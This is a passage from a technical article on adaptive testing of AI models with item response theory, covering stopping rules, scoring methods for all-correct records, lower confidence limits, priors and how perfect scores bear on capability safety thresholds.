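The limits on test length in ATLAS therefore affect whether a tester can detect a model above the bank's range. Li and colleagues set a minimum of 30 items to guard against lucky guesses and a few very informative early items, and a maximum of 500 to limit cost. At a precision target of 0.3, the average test took 32 items on WinoGrande and 30 on both TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. The minimum was determining the length, so a tester can learn almost nothing from a short test about whether the model is above the range. A model that solved 30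 items with discrimination a = 4 and difficulty b = 2 would finish at the minimum with an ability estimate of 2.92 and a standard error just under 0.3. (ATLAS uses the posterior mean and a guessing parameter, which would shift these figures somewhat.) At a target of 0.1, the same model would run to 500 items, which is 80% of the TruthfulQA bank, and the tester could detect the problem from the length of the test.

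Broken items weaken even that safeguard. If one answer key in twenty is wrong and discrimination is a = 3, each unavoidable failure adds about nine units of information, and the test reaches a standard error of 0.1 after about 215 items. Any model strong enough to answer every item correctly would then receive an ability estimate of 2.95.

The opposite failure, a test that never meets its stopping rule, can happen with a real bank. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models using a bank of 2,815 medical questions calibrated on more than 40,000 medical students. Each test stopped when the standard error reached 0.3, which took about 37 items on average, or 1.3% of the bank. But the item difficulties only run from −1.11 to 1.44, and the mean discrimination is 1.01. If every item had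 average parameters, a model that answered all 2,815 correctly would reach the end of the bank with an estimate near 6.1 and a standard error of 0.40, still above the 0.3 target.

Tests of people show the same pattern in milder form. In *A Computerized Adaptive Test for the Knowledge of Effective Parenting Test*, a validation study of a questionnaire for parents, 123 of 1,000 tests with a target of 0.50 ended only because they reached the 18-item limit. In 95 of those, the ability estimate was above 1. Whether a test reached its maximum length is therefore worth recording next to the score.

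### Precision supplied by the prior

Some programs instead stop the test when the posterior standard deviation reaches a target. It includes the prior, so it starts at 1 before the model has answered anything, whereas a standard error based on the answers alone starts at infinity. In the twenty-item example, the posterior standard deviation is 0.52, compared with the standard error of 0.59 calculated above. With a target of 0.5, a test using the posterior standard deviation would stop after about 25 correct answers, and one using the standard error would stop after just over 50.

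The prior can make an ability estimate look precise even when the test has only set a lower limit. Suppose a test has shown only that a model's ability is above 2.5. Under a standard normal prior, the posterior is the part of the bell curve above 2.5, with a mean of 2.82 and a standard deviation of 0.298. A rule that stops the test when the standard deviation reaches 0.3 would end it there, even though the answers put no upper limit on the model's ability. Raising the boundary to 3 shrinks the standard deviation to 0.27, because the tail of a normal curve falls off faster further out. So a harder bank makes the estimate look more precise without adding evidence about how far above the boundary the model is.

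*Interactions Between Termination Criteria and Ability Estimators in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2026) reports simulations that combined four ability estimators with four stopping rules. Under a standard-error rule, tests that used the posterior mean tended to stop too early. When the bank had only 100 items, concentrated at middling difficulty, tests under the same rule ran to maximum length for test-takers at the extremes of ability without reaching the target standard error. Banks of 500 items largely fixed this, but a larger bank helps only if some of the added items are hard enough.

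The paper suggests a minimum-information rule as a backup, which ends the test when no unused item offers enough information. The cutoff has to suit the items. Combs, English and colleagues (2019) used 0.7 in *Computer Adaptive Test Stopping Rules Applied to The Flexilevel Shoulder Functioning Test*. That cutoff would end a test made of right-or-wrong items with discrimination a = 1 before the first item, because such items never offer more than 0.25.

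Another option is to stop when the standard error stops changing, which *Variable Length Stopping Rules for Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing* describes as a hint that the bank is probably exhausted. *Customizing Computerized Adaptive Test Stopping Rules for Clinical Settings* advises against such rules because they left many more tests with low reliability in its simulations. For a model above the bank's range, a standard error that has stopped changing is more useful as a warning than as a stopping rule. A test that does stop for this reason should report it, so that readers don't mistake an exhausted bank for a finished measurement.

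### Identical records cannot be separated

Choi tested whether a better scoring model would fix this. He held a set of items fixed and raised the mean ability of a simulated population until a quarter of the test-takers had perfect scores. He then scored the answers with two models, an ordinary item response model and one that confines ability to a range from 0 to 1.

| Population mean | Perfect scores | Rank correlation with true ability in the top fifth, ordinary model | Same, bounded model | Distinct estimates in the top fifth, ordinary / bounded |
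|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.545 | 0.537 | 369 / 368 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.375 | 0.367 | 113 / 113 |
| 3 | 24.7% | 0.276 | 0.281 | 43.3 / 43.3 |

Both models lost the ability to rank the strongest test-takers, and by almost the same amount. Test-takers who get every item right on the same set of items have identical records, so any method that uses only right and wrong answers must give them identical scores. The simulated test-takers with perfect scores differed in true ability, but their answers could not be used to tell them apart.

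An adaptive test can hide this, because two models with perfect records may have answered different items. ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative items, so the models' estimates could differ slightly by chance. In the discrimination table above, twenty correct answers give estimates from 2.83 to 3.54, depending only on how steep the items were. Such a difference is not evidence that either model is stronger, and a leaderboard should show the two as tied at the top of the bank.

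### Information collapse and uncertain difficulty

Most items can provide almost no information even about models in the calibration group. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, examined 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks, calibrated on 12 models with a neural-network version of the four-parameter item response model. The share of items with near-zero information (below 0.0001) was 70.2% at the ability of the weakest model, 44.4% at that of the median model and 88.0% at that of the strongest.

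Mandujano Reyes computed those figures as if each item's difficulty were known exactly. A second calculation allowed for uncertainty in the difficulty by using a Laplace approximation, which replaces a posterior distribution with a normal curve centred on its peak. Averaging the information over that curve cut the share with near-zero information at the top from 88.0% to 6.5%.

For example, an item with a = 2 and an estimated difficulty of 2 offers 0.0013 units of information about a model at ability 6. If the difficulty estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5, the average information over the possible difficulties is 0.033, about 25 times as much, because the item might be much harder than estimated. The increase comes entirely from uncertainty about the item, so a correct answer may mean that the model is strong or that the item was as easy as estimated.

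The averaged figure is useful because it keeps a program from dismissing hard items whose difficulty was estimated from only a few solvers. But it doesn't restore the bank's ability to measure a strong model. The near-zero threshold is so low that all 29,309 items together would give a standard error of 0.58 if each sat exactly on it. Averaging beat the point estimates in eight of ten comparisons at choosing small subsets that recover the full ranking, but neither method reliably beat choosing items at random.

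### A checklist of warning signs

Few published thresholds exist for this purpose. The thresholds marked "proposed" below are rules of thumb derived from the arithmetic above and have not been tested on real models.

| Sign | Raise a flag when | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Run of successes | the model solves ten items in a row after selection has reached the hardest tenth of the bank | proposed |
| Missing failures | the reported ability implies at least three failures and the record has none, which has a chance of 5% or less | proposed |
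| Selection stuck | predicted success on the best unused item is above 90% | proposed |
| Stalled precision | doubling the number of answers cuts the standard error by less than 15% | proposed |
| Length limit | the test reaches its maximum without meeting its precision target | any precision rule with a maximum length |
| Grid edge | widening the grid moves the estimate by more than 0.05 | proposed |
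| Prior | doubling the prior's standard deviation moves the estimate by more than one standard error | proposed |
| Test length | the estimate rises by more than two standard errors between the halfway point and the end | proposed |
| Coverage | the estimate lies outside the span of the calibration models | Wang and colleagues |

The prior check deserves the most weight because it still works when a test stops early on steep items. After twenty correct answers on items with a = 4, doubling the prior's standard deviation raises the estimate from 2.83 to 3.15, a shift slightly larger than the standard error of 0.30. The missing-failures check, by contrast, finds less than one expected failure. The stalled-precision flag can also be triggered by a model of middling ability if the bank has a gap at that level and runs out of items, so it helps to look at which items the model failed. The tester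 should run the checks again after removing any broken items.

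## Estimating ability when every answer is correct

Once the checks suggest that a model is above the bank, the tester still has to decide what to report. Psychometricians have several ways to estimate ability from a perfect record, and in the twenty-item example the estimates range from about 4 to more than 7.

### Why the likelihood has no peak

For an all-correct record under the two-parameter model, the logarithm of the likelihood and its slope are

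$$\ell(\theta)=-\sum_j \ln\!\left(1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}\right),\qquad \ell'(\theta)=\sum_j a_j\,\bigl(1-P_j(\theta)\bigr).$$

When a model answers all twenty items correctly, its expected score at any finite ability is below the observed 20, because no finite ability makes success certain. Every term in the slope of the log-likelihood is therefore positive, so the likelihood keeps rising with ability and the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite.

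Briggs gives the example of a 31-item state mathematics test taken by 1,500 students. Two students had perfect scores and one scored zero, and the software returned plus infinity for the two and minus infinity for the one. Other programs may instead return a finite number that depends on where the search stopped. The usual search method, Newton–Raphson, divides the slope by the curvature to decide how far to move, and for a perfect record on items with a = 1 that step is never smaller than one unit. The estimate therefore keeps rising until the search reaches its step limit or rounding error stops it.

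In adaptive tests, the first few answers are often all correct, which makes the maximum likelihood estimate of ability infinite. According to *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, a common workaround is to use the posterior mean early in the test and switch to maximum likelihood for the final estimate. Most test-takers have missed at least one item by then, but a model above the bank's range may not have, in which case its final estimate is infinite.

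Under the two-parameter model, one success and one failure are enough to give the likelihood a peak, but this is no longer true when the model includes guessing. Suppose every item has a = 1 and a guessing parameter of 0.25, and an AI model fails an item at b = 0 and then solves two at b = 2. The likelihood is highest at minus infinity, because luck is the best explanation of the two successes. A third success at b = 2 moves the estimate to 2.05. A strong AI model could start a test this way if the first item's answer key were wrong.

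Guessing can also give the likelihood more than one peak, so a search for the maximum may stop at the wrong one. *Nonunique Solutions to the Likelihood Equation for the Three-Parameter Logistic Model* (Yen, Burket and Sykes, 1991) examined fourteen multiple-choice achievement tests of 20 to 50 items. All of them could produce response patterns with multiple peaks, and between 0 and 3.1% of real examinees had such a pattern. Earlier work had found none on tests of 20 items or more. Evaluating the likelihood over a wide grid of abilities can detect the problem with little computation.

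### Assigning a maximum score

The crudest remedy is to choose a top score, say 4, and give it to any model whose estimate is higher or infinite. This is easy to explain and doesn't depend on how many items the model took, but it discards information in the answers. With twenty items at b = 2, a model that solves 18 has a maximum-likelihood estimate of 4.20 and one that solves 19 has 4.94, so a cap of 4 gives both the same score as a model that solves all 20.

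Giving the constant only to perfect records is worse, since a model that solved everything would score 4 while a model with one failure would score 4.94. The constant has to be above any estimate an imperfect record can reach. The tester also has to reset it whenever a recalibration moves the zero of the scale.

### Subtracting a fraction of a point

Another approach comes from users of the Rasch model, the version of item response theory in which all items have the same discrimination. They lower the perfect score slightly, from n to n − ε, and find the ability at which that is the expected score. For n identical items, this gives

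$$\hat\theta=b+\frac1a\ln\frac{n-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

According to the manual page *EXTRSCORE= extreme score adjustment for extreme measures*, the widely used Rasch program Winsteps sets ε to 0.3 by default, and any value from 0.1 to 0.5 is reasonable. The statistician Joseph Berkson recommended 0.5, and work by John Tukey suggests about 0.167. The table applies these values to the twenty-item example.

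| Fraction subtracted | Ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.66 | 1.43 |
| 0.3 | 6.18 | 1.84 |
| 0.167 | 6.78 | 2.46 |
| 0.1 | 7.29 | 3.17 |

The answers are the same in every row. The manual says the adjustment has no "correct" size and advises changing it by 0.1 if the extreme scores look too far out or too bunched up on a plot. raschmeas.info's *the point is measurement* (2014) calls the choice "more a policy decision than psychometric issue".

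Wright's *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* (1998) lists eight ways of placing a perfect score and offers a rule of thumb for narrowing the range. The estimate should be at least one logit above the estimate for a score one point lower, and anything more than 1.2 logits above it needs convincing justification. In the example, one failure gives 4.94, so a perfect record should get between 5.94 and 6.14. A fraction of one third gives 6.08, which is within that range. The default of 0.3 gives an estimate slightly above the range, and 0.5 gives one below it.

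The article acknowledges that all eight methods assume that whoever gave the person the test thought it was relevant to them, so a perfect score suggests an ability only slightly above the test's range. This is reasonable for a pupil whose teacher picked the test, but not for a new AI model that gets the same item bank as every model before it, especially if the bank is a year or two old. Nobody matched the test to the model, so the model's ability could be far above the test's range.

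### Weighted likelihood

Warm (1989), in *Weighted likelihood estimation of ability in item response theory*, proposed multiplying the likelihood by a weight before looking for the peak. The aim was to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood, which tends to put strong test-takers too high and weak ones too low. In the one- and two-parameter models the weight is the square root of the Fisher information:

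$$\hat\theta_W=\arg\max_\theta\;L(\theta)\,\sqrt{I(\theta)}.$$

As ability rises above the items, the likelihood levels off but the information keeps falling, so the product has a peak. With n identical items and a perfect record, the product is proportional to $p^{\,n}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where p is the chance of success on one item. Setting the slope of its logarithm to zero gives

$$\left(n+\tfrac12\right)(1-p)=\tfrac12\,p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\theta_W=b+\frac{\ln(2n+1)}{a}.$$

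For twenty items with a = 1 and b = 2, the estimate is 2 + ln 41 = 5.71. For forty such items, it is 2 + ln 81 = 6.39.

The condition on p is equivalent to adding one imaginary item of the same difficulty to the record and counting it as half right and half wrong. Wright (1986), in *Bayes' Answer to Perfection*, reached the same formula this way, treating the decision to give someone a test as one item's worth of evidence that the test suits them. Two imaginary items, one right and one wrong, would give an estimate of 5.04, barely above the 4.94 that maximum likelihood gives a model with one failure. Wright warns that anyone who adds that much should adjust every record, because adjusting only the perfect ones will distort the order of the scores.

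Weighted likelihood has an advantage over the fractional adjustment because the tester doesn't have to choose a fraction. Magis and Verhelst (2016) proved in *On the Finiteness of the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability* that the estimate is finite for every response pattern under the one- to four-parameter models, whatever the number of items or their parameters. This includes the records with guessing on which maximum likelihood fails.

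The weight still acts like a prior. A density proportional to the square root of the information is known as Jeffreys' prior, and Magis and Raîche (2012), in *On the relationships between Jeffreys modal and weighted likelihood estimation of ability*, compare the two estimators. This prior takes its shape from the items. A bank with harder items produces a different prior for the same model, so the finite value reflects where the items are and not any knowledge about AI models. (Priors chosen to represent such knowledge are the subject of the next section.)

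The standard error is at least a good warning here. It is 1.47 after 20 correct answers and still 1.42 after 500. Additional correct answers at the same difficulty hardly reduce it, but steeper items do, because the standard error is divided by the discrimination parameter a.

### Fences

Maximum likelihood with fences, which K. T. Han proposed in 2016, adds two imaginary items to every record. One is very easy and counts as solved, and the other is very hard and counts as failed. Both are steep. The program then maximises

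$$\ln P_{LF}(\theta)+\ln\bigl(1-P_{UF}(\theta)\bigr)+\ell(\theta),$$

where $P_{LF}$ and $P_{UF}$ are the chances of success on the lower and upper fence items. Han's example puts the fences at b = −3.5 and b = 3.5, with a = 3. The upper fence should be harder than every real item in the test. Since each record now includes a failure, the estimate is always finite under the two-parameter model. Inside the fences, the imaginary answers are nearly certain and so have little effect.

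In the twenty-item example, the fenced estimate is 3.98, which is already past the fence. This estimate balances twenty correct answers against one imaginary wrong answer, and it rises to 4.56 with forty correct answers. It also depends on where the fences are. TestDesign's R function *mlef* puts them at ±5 with a = 5 by default, which changes the twenty-item estimate to 4.77.

Fences can also make the result look more precise than it is. At an ability estimate of 3.98, the twenty real items give a standard error of 0.68, and counting the fences as items lowers it to 0.53. With the TestDesign defaults, it falls from 0.95 to 0.42. The entire reduction comes from an invented failure, so a tester who uses fences should calculate the standard error without them.

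Şahin and Boztunç Öztürk (2019), in *Analyzing the Maximum Likelihood Score Estimation Method with Fences in ca-MST*, tested the method in simulated multistage tests, which adapt after each block of items instead of after each item. They used 159 mathematics items from TIMSS 2015, an international school assessment. The tests had two or three stages, with 5, 10, 15 or 20 items per stage. They simulated 5,000 students with normally distributed ability and 5,000 with ability spread evenly between −3 and 3. Combining these variations with three estimators gave 48 conditions. The table gives the root mean square error for the shortest and longest tests.

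| Test | Ability distribution | Maximum likelihood | Posterior mean | Fences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, 10 items in all | normal | 4.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Two stages, 10 items in all | even | 6.02 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Three stages, 60 items in all | normal | 1.34 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Three stages, 60 items in all | even | 2.52 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

An error of 6 on a scale where nobody is beyond 3 presumably comes mostly from records whose likelihood has no maximum, for which the software still had to give an estimate. Adding fences removed most of that error. The fenced estimates had slightly larger errors than the posterior mean but less bias at the extremes of ability, which is why Şahin and Boztunç Öztürk recommend them.

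The result doesn't apply to a model whose ability is above the bank's range. Fences work well when the tester knows roughly where the population's abilities end. In the evenly spread group, no student's ability was above 3, so fences at ±3.5 would enclose everyone. If a new AI model has a true ability of 7 and solves all twenty items, the estimate with those fences is about three units too low.

### What counts as a good extreme score

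School testing programmes face this problem every year, because some pupils answer every question correctly and their parents still expect a score. *Handling Extreme Scores in Vertically Scaled Fixed-Length Computerized Adaptive Tests* (2022) compared several remedies using simulations and data from a test already in use for pupils from kindergarten to the end of secondary school. The test used the Rasch model, had a fixed length and reported scores for all school years on one scale.

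The study's criteria for an all-correct score were that it be finite, higher than the maximum-likelihood estimate for a pupil with one wrong answer, and higher than the difficulty of the items the pupil saw. Constants and methods based on maximum likelihood met these criteria, as did the peak of the posterior when the prior had a standard deviation of 4 or more. Some methods behaved differently from grade to grade, or treated all-correct and all-incorrect records differently, so a remedy that suits one part of a scale may not suit another.

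In the twenty-item example, the condition on one wrong answer requires an estimate above 4.94. Weighted likelihood (5.71) and the Winsteps default (6.18) meet it. The fenced estimates (3.98 and 4.77) do not, although a perfect score still ranks highest if the tester scores every record with the same fences. These conditions don't test accuracy. They ensure that a perfect score gets a finite estimate and ranks highest, and a tester can check little else when the true ability is unknown.

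### The estimates grow with the test

The table shows what happens in the running example as the model keeps solving items of the same difficulty. The last column is the lower limit, which the next subsection explains.

| Correct answers, no failures | Fraction of 0.3 | Weighted likelihood | Fences at ±3.5 | 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.48 | 5.04 | 3.59 | 3.05 |
| 20 | 6.18 | 5.71 | 3.98 | 3.82 |
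| 40 | 6.89 | 6.39 | 4.56 | 4.55 |
| 100 | 7.81 | 7.30 | 5.48 | 5.49 |
| 500 | 9.42 | 8.91 | 7.11 | 7.11 |

(The last two columns converge by coincidence. A fence with a = 3 has almost the same effect on a long perfect record as a 5% error rate, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996.)

On long tests, each doubling of the number of items adds about 0.69 to every column, and this growth continues until the model fails an item. If one copy of a model takes twenty items and another takes forty, weighted likelihood gives them 5.71 and 6.39, and the difference comes only from the length of the test. The Winsteps manual has a similar case, where a perfect score on 6 easier items becomes 5.11 and a perfect score on 21 harder ones becomes 5.83.

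Steeper items again lower the estimate. After twenty items, weighted likelihood gives 5.71 with a = 1 but only 2.93 with a = 4. A point estimate for a perfect record therefore depends at least as much on the test as on the model, and comparing two such estimates from different tests is close to meaningless.

### A lower limit

A perfect record does rule out low abilities, and a tester can calculate which ones. The one-sided 95% lower limit, θ_L, is the ability at which the chance of answering everything correctly is exactly 5%:

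$$\prod_j P_j(\theta_L)=0.05.$$

For n identical items without guessing, each item then has a success chance of $q=0.05^{1/n}$, and

$$\theta_L=b+\frac1a\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With twenty items, q is 0.861 and the limit is 2 + 1.82 = 3.82. With forty, q is 0.928 and the limit is 4.55. A model below the limit would answer every item correctly less than 5% of the time. This limit also rises with test length, but the rise is justified because a longer perfect record is stronger evidence against low ability.

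The calculation still works with adaptive selection. If the program always picks the most informative item, an all-correct record can follow only one path through the bank, so its probability is still the product above. Leaving out the easy items from the start of the test lowers the limit slightly, which makes it more conservative.

The usual alternative, an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, works badly here. Liu, Han and Johnson (2017), in *The UMP Exact Test and the Confidence Interval for Person Parameters*, warn that intervals based on the normal curve are unreliable for short tests, and develop exact ones. In the example, weighted likelihood with its standard error gives a 90% interval from 3.30 to 8.13, which starts half a unit below the exact limit. The upper end has no basis, since a model with an ability of 20 would produce the same record almost every time.

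The lower limit avoids a prior, but it still depends on the item parameters and on the answers being independent:

- If every difficulty in the bank is 0.5 too high, the limit is also 0.5 too high.
- With a guessing parameter of 0.25, the twenty-item limit drops from 3.82 to 3.48.
- If the twenty items are really five sets of four near-copies, so that a model that solves one solves the whole set, the record is worth five answers and the limit is 2.20.
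- If the model saw the answers in training, the limit means nothing.

A cautious tester would recalculate the limit with item difficulties set at the low end of their uncertainty ranges and with only one item from each family, and publish the lowest result.

### What to report

The best response to a perfect record is a harder test. Wright recommends this too ("give harder items") before discussing what to do when that is inconvenient. If no harder items are ready, the lower limit is the most useful thing to publish, along with the number of items and their difficulties. The entry for the example could be "above 3.82 (95% confidence), 20 of 20 correct, all items at difficulty 2, no upper limit".

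ACER, an Australian test provider, tells teachers in its help page *Why was my student's scale score higher than the most difficult item* that a pupil who answers everything correctly will probably get a score above the hardest item, with a wide confidence band. The score may be an overestimate and could fall on a retest even if the pupil hasn't gone backwards. This is good advice for a teacher who knows the pupil, but readers of an AI leaderboard tend to see only the number, so they are likely to trust a point estimate more than they should.

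Two models with perfect records stay tied even if one has a lower limit of 4.55 after forty items and the other 3.82 after twenty, because the limits differ only in how many items each model was given. The tester can rank both above a model with one failure, but only with low confidence, because a model whose true ability is 4.94, the estimate for 19 out of 20, would answer all twenty of the same items correctly 36% of the time.

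It can be better to give no score when nobody has audited the hard items or ruled out contamination, or when the number will go into a further calculation, such as an average or a trend. For example, the best models of three successive years might score 1, 2 and 3, and the fourth year's model might solve all twenty items. A straight line fitted to the four points rises by 0.99 a year if the last model gets the fenced estimate of 3.98, but by 1.99 a year if it gets the 7.29 that comes from subtracting a tenth of a point, so a software setting would double the apparent rate of progress. Statistical methods for censored data accept "above 3.82" as an input, so they don't need an invented value for the fourth point.

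### Safety thresholds

Some tests are meant to show whether a model has reached a level of ability at which its developer must add safeguards. An all-correct record can show that a model has passed such a threshold but not that it hasn't, because the record gives only a lower limit on ability. If twenty correct answers give a lower limit of 3.82, they are good evidence that the model has passed a threshold of 3.5. They don't show whether it has passed a threshold of 4.5, because its ability could be 4 or 10.

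The table shows how many items a model must answer, all correctly, for the 95% lower limit to exceed a given threshold.

| Threshold | Items with b = 2 | Items with b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 5 |
| 4.5 | 38 | 7 |
| 5 | 62 | 10 |
| 6 | 166 | 24 |

Easy items can do the job in principle, but only in large numbers, and one wrong key among 166 would end the run.

To show that a model is below a threshold, the tester needs failures on sound items with difficulties near the threshold. A model with an ability of exactly 4 would solve at most one of ten items at b = 4 only about 1% of the time, so such a poor result would be strong evidence of an ability below 4. The failures count only if the model was trying and had the tools and time it would have in use.

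Point estimates don't show this asymmetry. With a threshold of 4.5, the fenced estimate of 3.98 looks like a pass for safety, although the answers give no evidence that the model is below 4.5. Capping scores at 4 is more dangerous, because no model could then exceed the threshold. A rule that compares test results with a threshold therefore needs a third outcome, "undetermined", for any model whose lower limit is below the threshold and whose answers set no upper limit. A developer relying on the test for safety has to treat that outcome as a possible breach until results on harder items resolve it.

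## Choosing a prior for a model stronger than the calibration models

A lower limit on a model's ability needs no prior, but most adaptive testing programs for AI models use a prior because it gives a usable estimate from the first answer. If a model answers every item correctly, the prior determines how high the estimate goes.

### Posterior mode, posterior mean and shrinkage

The posterior density is the likelihood multiplied by the prior density π and rescaled so that the total probability is one:

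$$p(\theta\mid u)=\frac{L(\theta)\,\pi(\theta)}{\int L(t)\,\pi(t)\,dt}.$$

The posterior mode is the ability at which this density is highest, and the posterior mean is the average ability under it. (Software manuals usually call them MAP and EAP, for maximum and expected a posteriori.) With a normal prior of mean m and standard deviation s, and n identical items all solved, the mode is where

$$a\,n\,\bigl(1-P(\theta)\bigr)=\frac{\theta-m}{s^2}.$$

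The left side is the upward push from the answers, and the right side is the prior's pull towards its centre, m, which is called shrinkage. Once ability is well above the items' difficulty, the push decays exponentially, while the pull grows in proportion to the distance from m. In the twenty-item example with a standard normal prior, the push at θ = 4 is 2.4 and the pull is 4, so the mode is lower, at 3.54, where the two are equal. The posterior mean is slightly higher, at 3.60, because the posterior has a longer upper tail.

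Both estimates are below 3.82, the 95% lower limit calculated from the answers alone, without a prior. About two thirds of the posterior probability is on abilities below that limit. The mode stays below the limit even with more correct answers. After forty, the mode is 4.16 and the limit is 4.55. Doubling the prior's standard deviation to 2 cuts the pull to a quarter, so the mode after twenty items rises to 4.76.

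Shrinkage toward the prior mean is mild when a model has failed a fair number of items near its own level. A standard normal prior contributes one unit of information. If the responses alone give an estimate with a standard error of 0.3, they contribute about 11 units, so the estimate keeps 92% of its distance from the prior mean. With a standard error of 0.1, it keeps 99%.

### Priors fitted to the calibration models

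The WILD study, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, estimates several abilities for each model at once. Its prior for a new model is a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training models' abilities. It uses the posterior mode as its estimate and starts the search at the prior mean. This is meant to keep estimates stable when there are very few answers, and it seems to work. After 16 adaptively chosen items, the method predicted accuracy on 112 held-out tasks with an average error below seven percentage points.

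This is a sensible prior for a typical newcomer. *Adaptive EAP Estimation of Ability in a Microcomputer Environment* (Bock and Mislevy, 1982) explains that no estimator has a smaller mean square error than the posterior mean, averaged over the population that the prior describes. The WILD study's randomly chosen test models come from that population. A model drawn at random from 56 has less than a 2% chance of being the strongest.

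A standard normal prior gives an ability above 4 a probability of about one in 30,000. That may describe the existing models fairly, but it is little help in predicting the ability of a record-breaking model, which is not a random draw from the same population. Its developer built it to beat the calibration models, and testers are interested in it because it probably does.

Choi measured the effect of shrinkage in a simulation with 1,500 test-takers and 25 items. The task was to estimate what share of the whole bank each person could solve. When the test-takers resembled the calibration group, the ordinary item response model had a typical error of 0.075, compared with 0.083 for the plain percentage correct. When their mean ability was three standard deviations higher, the model's error rose to 0.094, while the plain percentage's error fell to 0.054. According to Choi, shrinkage had no benefit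 in that case.

The WILD study includes a small check on Sonnet 4.6, a reasoning model outside its pool, and reports no significant loss of accuracy. This is only weak evidence that the prior is harmless for strong models, because the check measured the accuracy of predicted task scores. A model with an ability of 3.54 should solve an item with b = 0 about 97% of the time, and a model at 6 nearly always, so a large error in ability barely changes the prediction.

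When a test measures several abilities, a prior can also push an estimate away from the prior's centre. Jordan (2022), in *On Reverse Shrinkage Effects and Shrinkage Overshoot*, gives the example of a person whose estimated IQs, based on answers alone, are 112 for numerical ability and 104 for verbal ability. With a prior centred at 100 on both, the estimates become 108 and 106, so the verbal estimate rises, away from 100. This can happen when items draw on both abilities or when the abilities are correlated in the prior. So a tester who uses a covariance prior like the one in the WILD study can't assume that the prior makes every estimate too low.

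### Evidence from tests of people

Psychometricians have known about this bias for decades and have mostly accepted it. Bock and Mislevy simulated 100 adaptive tests at each of several abilities from −3 to 3. With a reliability of about 0.9 or better, the bias was at most about 0.1 standard deviations for 95% of the population and became appreciable only at more extreme abilities. But their simulation always supplied an item matched to the current estimate, so the bank never ran out of hard items.

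Bock and Mislevy also mention a correction, which divides the estimate's distance from the prior mean by the reliability (one minus the ratio of posterior to prior variance). In the twenty-item example, it raises the posterior mean from 3.60 to 4.91. With a prior standard deviation of 2, it raises the posterior mean from 5.02 to 6.37, so the corrected estimate depends on the prior as much as the uncorrected one does. They advise against using the correction routinely because it increases the average error over the population.

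The best argument for keeping a prior comes from *Effectiveness of Item Response Theory (IRT) Proficiency Estimation Methods*, a 2015 study by the Educational Testing Service of tests that adapt in stages. At extreme levels of proficiency, the prior's reduction in standard error outweighed the bias it added. This supports using a prior for a strong pupil who still fails some items, but when a model fails none, the smaller standard error comes from the prior and not from the answers.

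Bias matters more when a score is used to assign a category. In *Effects of estimation bias on multiple-category classification*, Yang, Poggio and Glasnapp found that estimators with a prior were more likely to put people in a category too close to the middle. For a model that solved all twenty items, the posterior probability of an ability above a safety threshold of 4.5 is about 5% with a standard normal prior and 70% with a prior standard deviation of 2. A developer could therefore change whether the model passes or fails by changing the default standard deviation of the prior.

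### Alternatives to the standard normal prior

The table shows the twenty-item example under six priors. For comparison, the last column gives the mode for a model that solved ten of the twenty.

| Prior | Mode, 20 of 20 correct | Mean, 20 of 20 correct | Mode, 10 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, SD 1 | 3.54 | 3.60 | 1.66 |
| Normal, mean 0, SD 2 | 4.76 | 5.02 | 1.90 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom, scale 1 | 5.35 | 7.50 | 1.77 |
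| Flat from −6 to 6 | 6.00 | 5.24 | 2.00 |
| Flat from −10 to 10 | 10.00 | 7.59 | 2.00 |
| Normal, mean 4, SD 0.5 (trend) | 4.41 | 4.43 | 2.92 |

The easiest change is to use a wider normal prior. Any program that accepts a standard normal prior should accept a standard deviation of 2, and the wider prior hardly changes the scores of models with both successes and failures. But a perfect record doesn't help the tester choose the width. A standard deviation of 4 gives a posterior mode of 5.96, and each doubling of the standard deviation adds about 1.2 to the score.

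A heavy-tailed prior, such as Student's t distribution, pulls on ordinary models about as hard as a standard normal prior does. For distant values its pull gets weaker instead of stronger. With three degrees of freedom the pull is

$$\frac{4\theta}{3+\theta^2},$$

which peaks at 1.15 near θ = 1.7 and then fades. This suits a field in which most new models are unremarkable and a few are far ahead. It is also easy to try: the software in *Customizable Bayesian adaptive testing with Python* accepts any continuous density as a prior. But the tail that lets a strong model escape shrinkage also decides how far it gets. After twenty correct answers the mode and the mean are more than two units apart, and there is still about a 5% chance that ability is above 14.

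A flat prior within bounds does not pull the estimate towards the average. The posterior mode equals the maximum-likelihood estimate if that is inside the bounds. For a perfect record, the mode is the upper bound, and the posterior mean is roughly halfway between that bound and 5.5, which is about where the likelihood levels off. The score for a perfect record therefore depends on the upper bound the tester chooses.

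*Regularized Bayesian calibration and scoring of the WD-FAB IRT model*, a paper on a work-disability assessment, defends a bounded prior (a normal curve cut off at both ends) on the grounds that scoring a person means interpolating that person into an already calibrated IRT model. This argument is fair for patients who resemble the calibration sample, but it doesn't apply to an AI model stronger than every calibration model, because scoring that model requires extrapolation.

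Bounded priors can reduce bias within the range an item bank covers. Wang, Hanson and Lau replaced the normal prior with a beta distribution, which has fixed ends, in *Reducing Bias in CAT Trait Estimation* (1999). This significantly reduced bias in fixed-length adaptive tests, though total error rose slightly.

### A prior centred on the trend

The tester usually also knows a new model's release date. *To Score or Not to Score?*, a simulation study of personality and skill scales, notes that background information in the prior can reduce shrinkage towards the population mean. For AI models, the release date is quite informative. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading models gained 0.55 units a year on their scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

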